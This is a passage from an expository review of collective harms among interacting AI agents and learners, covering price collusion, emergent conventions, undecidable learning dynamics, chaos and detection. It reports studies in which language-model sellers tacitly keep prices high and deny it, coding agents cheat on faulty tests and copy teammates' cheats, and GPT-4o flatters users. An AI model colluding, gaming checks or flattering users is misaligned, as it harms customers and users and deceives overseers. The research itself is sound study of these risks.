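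Slow learning can still be expensive for customers. Pairs of sellers that did not learn from their rival's prices typically needed 600,000 periods to become competitive, which would take over a year if they changed prices every minute. Slow learning is also a reason to doubt that Q-learning is a practical danger. At one of the middle settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier.

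### Petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations that adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises the result for places with two competing stations. Margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

The pattern fits programs that respond to each other. If the software were merely better at working out what drivers will pay, a lone adopter should have gained too. A trial at one station would therefore have missed the effect. The pattern does not prove that the programs learned to punish price cuts, since companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Stations also chose whether to adopt it, so some of the rise might have another cause. Other field studies also support the interpretation that pricing programs affect each other. Musolff (2022) found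 repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods. Each seller had access to the last 100 periods' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

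In an initial test as the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found nearly the best price within 100 periods in all three runs. A shopkeeper would want this from a pricing tool, but a test with one seller can't show how two will behave together. When two GPT-4 sellers competed, prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers compared. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. When the instructions repeatedly emphasized profit instead, prices were higher still and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

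To find out why, the researchers rewound their simulations and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then set substantially higher prices. Notes about avoiding price wars were therefore one cause of the high prices, though perhaps not the only one. Questioning the model would not have revealed the problem, because when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion, its answer was no.

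The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 sellers reached an average price of 1.79. Their profit gain was about 43%, half that of the Q-learning sellers, but they needed at most 250 periods to reach it. They would have earned much more if both had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers or runs.

How a company connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the first, the model received the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price in every period. Two such sellers kept prices high even when customers bought only from the cheaper one. In the second, the model received a summary of its own past profits and issued probabilities for different prices every 25 periods. Two of these sellers moved towards competitive prices. When the two sellers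 used different arrangements, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. An auditor who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

It is also unclear how well sellers can sustain such pricing when they differ. The theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) implies that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. However, Fish and colleagues found that telling both sellers to prefer earlier profits hardly changed the average price. Real sellers may be more alike than expected if many of them rely on the same few models. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how collusion can become easier when two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model.

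### Conventions that favour one option

A careful developer might suspect that high prices will occur, because sellers profit from them. Populations of agents can also develop a preference that none of them had at the start and that benefits nobody. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired two random agents from a population of 24. Each agent picked a one-letter name from a shuffled list of ten. Both gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

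With three of the four language models tested, all agents used the same letter by about round 15. Agents running on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached a consensus.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all ten were equally useful and should have won about equally often. The letters that won most often differed between models. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, individual preferences may explain this, because agents with empty memories already chose some letters more than others. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, but certain letters still won more often in their populations.

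The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with only two letters. When the letters were M and Q, agents' first choices showed no significant bias. In the second meeting, agents followed a rule that favored neither letter. After a match, 99.4% kept their letter, and after a mismatch, 97.3% switched. The imbalance appeared in the third meeting.

An agent whose first two meetings both failed might remember that the pair's choices were M and Q in the first meeting and Q and M in the second. With this memory, the agent chose M with probability 0.848. If it treated the two letters alike, swapping them in its memory would make it choose Q with probability 0.848. Instead, it chose Q with probability 0.451 and M with probability 0.549. If the two memories are equally common, agents with one or the other choose M about 70% of the time overall.

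Repeated meetings then amplify the difference. When two agents each pick M with probability 0.7, they match on M in 49% of meetings and on Q in 9%. Agents tend to repeat a letter that has just produced a match, so M becomes more common. This makes further matches on M more likely, until every agent uses it.

A test of one agent with an empty memory would find nothing. A tester could instead test the agent with every possible memory, which is easy with two letters and two meetings. With ten letters and five meetings, each meeting has 100 possible outcomes, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, full memories. The tester would need to know which of these memories the population produces.

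The game is harmless, and these models are old. The instructions also asked each model to predict a player's next choice, so the responses may partly reflect guesses about how players behave. But the mechanism does not depend on letters and could equally favour one of several ways of doing a task. Undoing a convention can be difficult. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the population switched only if there were enough of these agents, and overturning a favoured letter took more of them.

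### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also copy each other's work directly. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, stop and report the problem, or cheat, for example by making its program return the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counted once per round, and most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

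When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had marked this code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when this record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

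Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the teammates' influence, because the agents' own choices, rather than chance, determined which records contained a cheat, and some problems may tempt every member of a team to cheat. In a cleaner experiment, which used records Vaid had prepared, a single accepted cheat raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. Among GPT-4.1 agents the share went up from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra agents showed a smaller rise, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

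Catching a cheat only weakly protected against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but their code stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated as well. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

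Two explanations fit these results, and both are probably partly right. First, an "accepted" label can act as permission, which explains why agents copied the same code less often without the label. Second, even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution fails.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Imitation explains only part of this cheating, since in a separate experiment seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating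 from 0% to 14%. On the second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the task.

An agent that picks up the habit of cheating on one task can carry it into the next. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat get accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

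*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (The Next Web) describes a similar case outside these experiments, in a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the result. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

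Such incidents make it hard to tell whether seeing exploits causes agents to cheat or whether agents already inclined to cheat seek exploits out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board, which they probably found only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's prepared records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. They support the claim that exposure itself causes cheating, at least on programming problems with a test that honest code cannot pass.

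### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the site's first eight months, when some 185,000 active agents wrote about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

Many collective patterns on Moltbook resembled those on human forums. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most received little attention, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age. But on Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Moltbook discussions also grew mostly through direct replies, with few long exchanges.

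These regularities are collective outcomes, but they are not enough to identify the mechanism that produced them. The resemblance could come from the agents' training on human writing or from the site's ranking of posts, which works much like Reddit's. None of the patterns is harmful in itself, and the analysis does not test whether agents copied bad behaviour from one another.

It is also uncertain how independent the agents were. A security company found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account acted autonomously. De Marzo and colleagues excluded accounts that never posted or commented, but people may have directed some of the remaining accounts. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of what a large site for AI agents looks like than of what agents do to one another without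 human direction.

### Where these harms fit

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. They also name seven risk factors behind these failures. Agents may hold private information (information asymmetries), a small change among a few connected agents may alter what the whole group does (network effects), and training or users' choices may favour bad behaviour (selection pressures). Agents that adapt to one another may enter dangerous feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). The remaining factors are problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (new goals or capabilities that arise from a combination of harmless parts) and security weaknesses.

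High prices among learning sellers are a standard case of collusion. The Braess network is a case of conflict, which includes situations where each agent's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The runaway feedback loops in lending and policing are examples of destabilising dynamics.

Biased conventions are better described as a network effect than as any of the three failures, since a slight imbalance in how single agents respond changes what the whole population does. The agents share the goal of matching and achieve it, in a setting where nobody wanted them to compete. The spread of cheating also involves network effects, which include errors that pass from agent to agent and failures that many copies of the same model share. A faulty check that rewards cheats adds a selection pressure. The agents in Vaid's networks only read their neighbours' code and had no need to cooperate, so collusion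 is not a good fit for the cheating. An evaluator who checked only whether agents cooperate and compete when they should could overlook both harms.

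## Whether collective outcomes can be derived from the learning rules

The high prices, lopsided conventions and spreading cheats among AI agents came to light because researchers ran the agents and watched what happened. It would be cheaper and safer to work such results out beforehand from the rules by which the agents learn. A mathematical argument implies that no general method can do this:

1. An analyst knows how every agent learns and what every combination of choices pays.
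2. The learning rules and the starting point together fix everything the group does afterwards.
3. For some learning rules, no procedure can determine for every starting point whether the group will ever reach a given set of states.
4. A harmful collective outcome is a set of states, for example all those in which one company has more than 90% of the market.
5. Therefore, no general method can tell in advance whether a group of learners will cause harm.

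Assuming that the analyst knows every learning rule is generous, but dropping the assumption would only make prediction harder. The step about procedures is the surprising one, and it relies on a theorem.

### An equation for learning

The theorem concerns the replicator equation, which biologists use to model evolution and which also describes a simple way of learning:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

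Here xᵢ is the share of the population that makes choice i, or the probability that a single learner makes it. The table A lists what each choice earns against each of the others. (Ax)ᵢ is what choice i earns against the current mix of choices, and xᵀAx is the population's average earnings. A choice spreads when it earns more than the average and declines when it earns less. The change is proportional to the number of agents already making that choice.

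Suppose 50% of a population plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, and that a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. Rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does well, then rock, then paper again.

The three shares in this mix circle forever around the equilibrium of one third each, and each share swings between about 18% and 52%. Their growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the shares stays at its starting value of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The product at equilibrium would be 0.037, so the population can never reach equilibrium.

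The long-run average of each share is nevertheless exactly one third. Rock's growth rate equals the share of scissors minus the share of paper. Rock ends every cycle where it began, so this difference averages zero. The same reasoning applies to the other two choices, so all three averages are equal. The constant product also implies that rock's share will exceed 50% in every cycle but never 53%, and this can be derived without computing the path.

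### A game that can run any program

Larger games may not have such a constant. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) showed in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that the replicator equation can approximate essentially any smooth system of equations as closely as desired. As an example, they reproduced the Lorenz system, the standard illustration of the "butterfly effect".

A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, constructed a game in which a learning population carries out the steps of a computer program. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. The construction has three steps:

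1. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas had already found equations for a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere that imitate a universal computer, which can run any program. The program and its input determine where the point starts. The point enters a certain region if and only if the program stops with a certain output.
2. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations to the space around the sphere, so that every path is drawn towards it, and shifted everything so that all coordinates are positive.
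3. The equations then belong to a family that ecologists use for competing species. A result from the 2021 paper turns any member of this family into the replicator equation of some game, without approximation.

In the resulting game, the population reaches a certain set of mixes if and only if the program stops. No procedure can predict this for every starting mix, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

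"No-regret" in the title means that an individual learner is guaranteed, in the long run, to earn on average at least as much as it would have earned by sticking to its best single choice. Learners that follow the replicator equation have this guarantee, even in the constructed game.

The theorem proves that such games exist but does not show that they are common. The construction may need as many as 1.25 × 10¹⁷ choices, although Andrade and colleagues think this bound is loose. The exact starting mix encodes the program, so a slightly different mix may stand for a different program.

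*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* goes a little too far when it concludes that even whether learners get close to an equilibrium is undecidable. The target regions in its proof represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria. The workshop version more cautiously calls closeness to equilibrium "a special case of reachability". An undecidable problem can have easy special cases. For example, whether a program will stop is undecidable in general, but easy to decide for programs without loops.

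Real learners also update in separate steps, not continuously. The standard stepwise counterpart of the replicator equation is multiplicative weights, which multiplies the weight of each choice after every round by a factor that depends on what that choice earned. Andrade and colleagues proved that this rule, with small enough steps, can run any program whose outcome is settled within some fixed number of steps. They left open whether it can run every program, and nobody appears to have published an answer.

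*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that no easily computed learning rule with certain properties can lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game, unless standard assumptions about computational difficulty are wrong. An analyst therefore can't compute an equilibrium and assume that learners will reach it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a learning rule can be easy to simulate but hard to steer optimally, so someone who foresees a harm may still struggle to find the best way to prevent it.

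### Chaos in ordinary games

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two paths have little in common. Unlike undecidability, chaos does not require a specially constructed game. Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated pairs of players learning games with 50 possible moves and random payoffs in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Each player kept a score for every move, and at each step reduced the old score by a fraction α and added what the move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. Players then chose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). A small α gives players a long memory, and a large β makes their choices sensitive to small differences in score.

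The two players' strategies usually settled when one player's gain was roughly the other's loss and memories were short, but they cycled or became chaotic when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated case, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become very likely. Payoffs also had quiet spells and bursts of large fluctuations, much like prices in financial markets.

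Galla and Farmer could still calculate roughly where the boundary between stable and unstable learning lies, using only the ratio α/β and the relation between the players' payoffs. They propose using this boundary to predict how learning will behave in any complicated two-player game. The boundary is only a rough guide for real games, because a market or a road network is not a random table of payoffs.

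Road networks can become chaotic for a simpler reason. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, analysed drivers who choose between two routes by multiplicative weights. As an invented example, suppose each car on road A adds 0.03 minutes to everyone's trip there, and each car on the wider road B adds 0.01 minutes. In equilibrium, a quarter of the drivers take A and both trips take equally long. Every day, the ratio of A-drivers to B-drivers changes by a factor of exp(−0.05 × m), where m is the number of minutes by which A was slower the day before. If x is today's share on road A, tomorrow's share is

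x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))],

where b is the equilibrium share of 0.25 and a is 0.002 times the number of drivers.

| Day | Share on A, 4,000 drivers | Share on A, 10,000 drivers | Share on A, 10,000 drivers, slightly different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 28% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 24% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 26% | 58% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
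| 7 | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| 8 | 25% | 33% | 74% |

Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies any deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b). With 4,000 drivers this factor is −0.5, so deviations halve and change sign. With 10,000 it is −2.75, so they nearly triple. The equilibrium becomes unstable above 5,333 drivers, although the roads and the learning rule do not change. With 10,000 drivers, a change of one percentage point on the first day leads to a difference of about 40 points a week later.

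Earlier research showed that such games typically become chaotic once there are enough drivers. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that chaos can persist even if drivers adapt the size of their steps, taking larger steps when the two routes have performed about equally well and smaller steps when one is clearly better. Chaos here means that infinitely many starting points have paths that keep coming arbitrarily close to one another and separating again.

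Chaos is more likely in the model than on real roads because all the model's drivers react on the same day, to the same information and with the same strength. If only some of them reconsidered their route each day, the population would overshoot less.

### What remains predictable

Undecidability concerns whether something will *ever* happen. If a rule works in steps and the starting point is known exactly, anyone can find out whether something will happen in the next thousand rounds by calculating those rounds. Regulators and companies mostly need answers about a limited period like this.

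The assumption that the rules determine everything that happens is also doubtful, because people and many AI systems choose partly at random. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved that even a little random noise prevents a system from running arbitrary programs. Although noise makes the next few steps harder to predict, it makes long-run statistics, such as the share of time the system spends in each state, computable. These statistics are often more useful for judging a harm than knowing whether it will occur at least once.

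*Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends this result and sets an upper bound on the computing time required, but only for systems with a fixed number of dimensions. A large population of different learners has many dimensions, so a computation that is possible in principle may take far too long.

Some long-run averages can also be predicted even when daily outcomes are chaotic. In the two-road example, road A's long-run average share of drivers is 25%. Each day, the logarithm of the ratio of A-drivers to B-drivers falls by a fixed multiple of road A's share minus 25%. The logarithm stays within fixed bounds, so the daily differences from 25% must average out to zero over time.

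However, the average share is a poor measure of the harm. If all 10,000 drivers kept to the equilibrium, each trip would take 75 minutes. Over the eight days in the table, the average trip takes about 95 minutes, because on most days one of the roads is badly overcrowded. A forecaster would need to predict how widely the share varies as well as its average.

When learning steps are small, this difficulty disappears and the outcome can be found with simple arithmetic. If a is 4 or less, drivers never overshoot, and the share on A moves steadily to 25% from any start at which both roads are in use. For 10,000 drivers, this means reacting at most a fifth as strongly as in the table.

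The same holds for the Braess network, where the new link is always at least five minutes faster than the old routes. Under the learning rule in the example, the ratio of drivers on the old routes to drivers on the link falls by at least 22% a day. If only 1% of drivers use the link at first, 99% will use it within 37 days, so the outcome is fully predictable even if it surprises the planners.

Congestion games are easier to predict than most because they have a potential, a single quantity that falls whenever a driver switches to a faster route. If the steps are small enough, learning keeps lowering this quantity. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) develops a measure of how close a game is to having one. The measure indicates whether standard learning rules will settle, which avoids having to test many starting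 points. It also works for some auctions and contests that earlier criteria did not cover.

The pessimistic argument therefore rules out only a method that works for every group of learners. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

### Luck and missing data

Even the right model may be unable to predict a single event if chance decides much of it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to measure this limit on Twitter. They used 852 million posts with links, written by about 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks of the month to predict how often other users would share each post, using only information available before posting, and tested them on the last week.

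They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation between posts that a forecast accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Facts about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how often others had shared the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, and further information hardly helped.

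To find out how much of the remaining error was luck, the researchers simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They started each kind of post from the same user 1,000 times. With perfect knowledge of who posted and how infectious the post was, the best possible R² was 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious and 0.60 if infectiousness varied by 15% between posts. The limit probably fell because highly infectious posts have the least certain results. Imperfect knowledge lowered it further. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

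The 0.48 may not be a permanent limit, because the models of 2016 used little information about a post's content beyond its topic and source. A current language model could take the post itself as input. The simulated limit of 0.60 applies regardless of the forecaster's skill, but it assumes a very simple model of how posts spread.

Luck also matters less for averages than for single events. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, although its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Total travel time and market concentration combine many choices, so they resemble that average, at least when chance affects people independently. A stock-market crash or one false rumour is more like a single cascade. Waiting a little helps in predicting such events, because forecasts improve a lot once a cascade's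 early growth is visible.

### Predicting the effect of population size

A less ambitious approach is to predict how one mechanism changes as a population grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, break down the effect E of a mechanism in a population of N agents:

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) · Δⱼ(N) + interactions.

Each j is a route by which the mechanism can affect a decision. The exposure qⱼ is the share of decisions the route reaches, and the response Δⱼ is how much it changes a decision it reaches. Exposure can often be read from the program code. If a response is unknown or routes interact in unknown ways, the method gives no overall prediction.

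The main example is gossip. Simulated agents repeatedly decide whether to give something to a partner. When an agent refuses, the partner tells four randomly chosen others, who then become less likely to give to the agent that refused. The average probability of giving is 0.65, and hearing a bad report cuts it to a fifth of that, 0.13, so the response is −0.52.

| Population and type of information | Exposure | Exposure × response | Measured effect on giving |
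|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, gossip | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| 1,000 agents, gossip | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | about 0.93 | −0.48 | about −0.48 |

Gossip almost stops working in the larger group, although every agent is as ready to punish as before. The fall in exposure can also be calculated. With 1,000 agents, about 35% of decisions are refusals, each refusal produces four reports, and a report lasts ten rounds on average. Each agent should therefore hold reports on about 0.35 × 4 × 10 / 999 = 1.4% of the others, close to the measured 1.3%. Public records avoid this problem because every agent can see them.

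The same reasoning implies that gossip fails at a population proportional to its reach (how many agents hear a report) times its lifetime. Wu and Xiao tested this by estimating an exponent, which should be 1 if doubling reach or lifetime doubles that population. They found 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Gossip failed at the same population, about 63, whether reports reached six agents and lasted ten rounds or reached three agents and lasted twenty.

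This was the second experiment. In the first, agents could remember only 20 reports, and the exponent was 0.245, so doubling the reach raised the point of failure by only about 18%. New reports probably pushed old ones out of memory. The second experiment removed the memory limit but also changed the definition of failure, so it doesn't show which change altered the result.

These successes come from an easy case. The agents in the gossip example do not learn, so they respond the same way throughout. The Q-learning sellers learned how to respond to a price cut, so nobody could have found that response in the code at the start.

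For language models, the response has to be measured. Wu and Xiao told models that three participants had complained about a partner and varied the stated size of the group. They detected an effect of group size only when the report gave the percentage as well as the number of complaints. They predicted that a DeepSeek model would give to the partner 40% of the time in a group of 40 and 68% in a group of 200, with a margin of 20 points. The results were 50% and 71%. They also predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would ignore group size, but this prediction failed all four tests. The model reacted sharply once the percentage was high enough.

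Small changes in wording can therefore alter how a mechanism works in a large population. The measurements may also go out of date. The share of agents that gave without any information about their partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model name stayed the same. Direct comparisons, such as whether a complaint about the partner reduces giving, were more stable.

Wu and Xiao list twelve predictions or tests that failed, gave no clear answer or were badly designed. They recorded their predictions before running the experiments, but did so internally rather than with an independent registry. On another team's model, they correctly predicted the shape of the change but placed the turning point too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The method is therefore good for choosing which population sizes to test, but not for setting a precise safety limit.

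### A threshold that moves

For more complicated populations, researchers still have to find the danger point by running simulations. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang et al., 2026) simulates a financial market in which agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days. Some agents are harmful and run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a profit. A run counts as a collapse if the misleading messages spread widely while the price is badly distorted or trading is very difficult.

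With 100 agents, half of the runs collapsed when 4.7% of the agents were harmful. With 2,000 agents, 2.2% was enough. The threshold is neither a fixed percentage nor a fixed number, since it rose from about 5 harmful agents to 44. Each doubling of the population lowered the critical percentage by about 14% and raised the critical number by about 71%. A developer who tested 100 agents would conclude that 3% of harmful agents is usually tolerable, but in a market of 2,000 that would be 60 agents, well above the threshold of 44.

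A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market. Below the threshold, each doubling of the population reduced the severity of the damage by about 46%.

The properties of individual agents predicted the threshold poorly. Making agents follow the opinions of others more closely barely changed the threshold, even though their decisions then depended more on messages. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points.

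Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve relating the threshold to population size using six population sizes, but did not derive the relationship from the agents' rules. Most of the agents follow fixed rules, and only a few are language models. In a smaller check with up to 1,000 agents, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no change, although five other language models gave results in the same direction.

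The threshold also depends heavily on the kind of manipulation. When harmful agents with a large audience promoted an asset, the market collapsed at a share of between 0.3% and 1%. When they placed fake orders, it collapsed at between 10% and 15%. When they faked trading volume, it did not collapse even at 12%, the highest share tested. A threshold measured for one scheme therefore does little to predict the threshold for another, even in the same simulated market.

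## Recognising a harmful collective change

Because danger points are hard to predict, people who run large systems also need to notice harm once it begins. Detection needs an indicator, a baseline and an alarm rule. An indicator is a measurable quantity that indicates a harm nobody can measure directly. Observers compare it with a baseline, which is an earlier or expected state or trend, to see whether something has changed. The alarm rule sets how large a difference calls for action. A smoke detector, for example, measures particles in the air, compares them with the level in clean air and sounds when the difference exceeds a set limit.

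### A flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

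OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company's checks did not stop the release. Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable ratings than to the testers' unease and launched the new version.

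OpenAI had a sensible baseline in the previous version, but it had no measure of sycophancy and no rule that allowed testers' doubts to block a launch. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good.

The A/B test was also weak because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used as a new training reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers help anyone. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

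### Choosing what to measure

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that data such as user ratings, though easy to collect in large quantities, are a biased guide to what people value. She defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the algorithms' task of predicting observable behaviour and the human goals that the predictions should serve. Clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so collecting more clicks or predicting them better doesn't close the gap. Lerman recommends asking people about their considered preferences, measuring their well-being directly and following the same people over time.

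Her paper is a theoretical argument, but a large study of chatbot conversations supports part of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe signs of any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

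The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. When users had evidently adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written, their ratings were well below average, and many expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harms that people recognise, but relying on them may reward chatbots for harms that go unnoticed. Lerman's surveys would partly share this weakness, because someone who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy may sincerely report being better informed, so detecting the harm requires checking the belief itself.

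An average can also hide who gains and who loses. When the first 500 drivers in the Braess network take the new link, they save 20 minutes each, while the other 3,500 lose 2.5. A city that monitored only the average would record a small improvement, although seven out of eight drivers were worse off. Similarly, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality.

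Reporting results by group solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a company applies it separately to 20 unrelated groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company can make the test stricter for each group, but then it will miss more real harms. It helps to decide beforehand which groups matter most.

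Some collective harms don't appear in any individual's data. Lerman describes the 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists. The songs were ranked by earlier downloads, and the researchers ran several identical copies of the market. A few songs took most of the downloads, but a song's popularity varied widely between copies. Quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, predicted success poorly. An observer of one copy could have measured how concentrated the downloads were, but not how much of a song's success was luck. Measuring luck required comparing several copies, which a real platform seldom has.

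### Baselines and control charts

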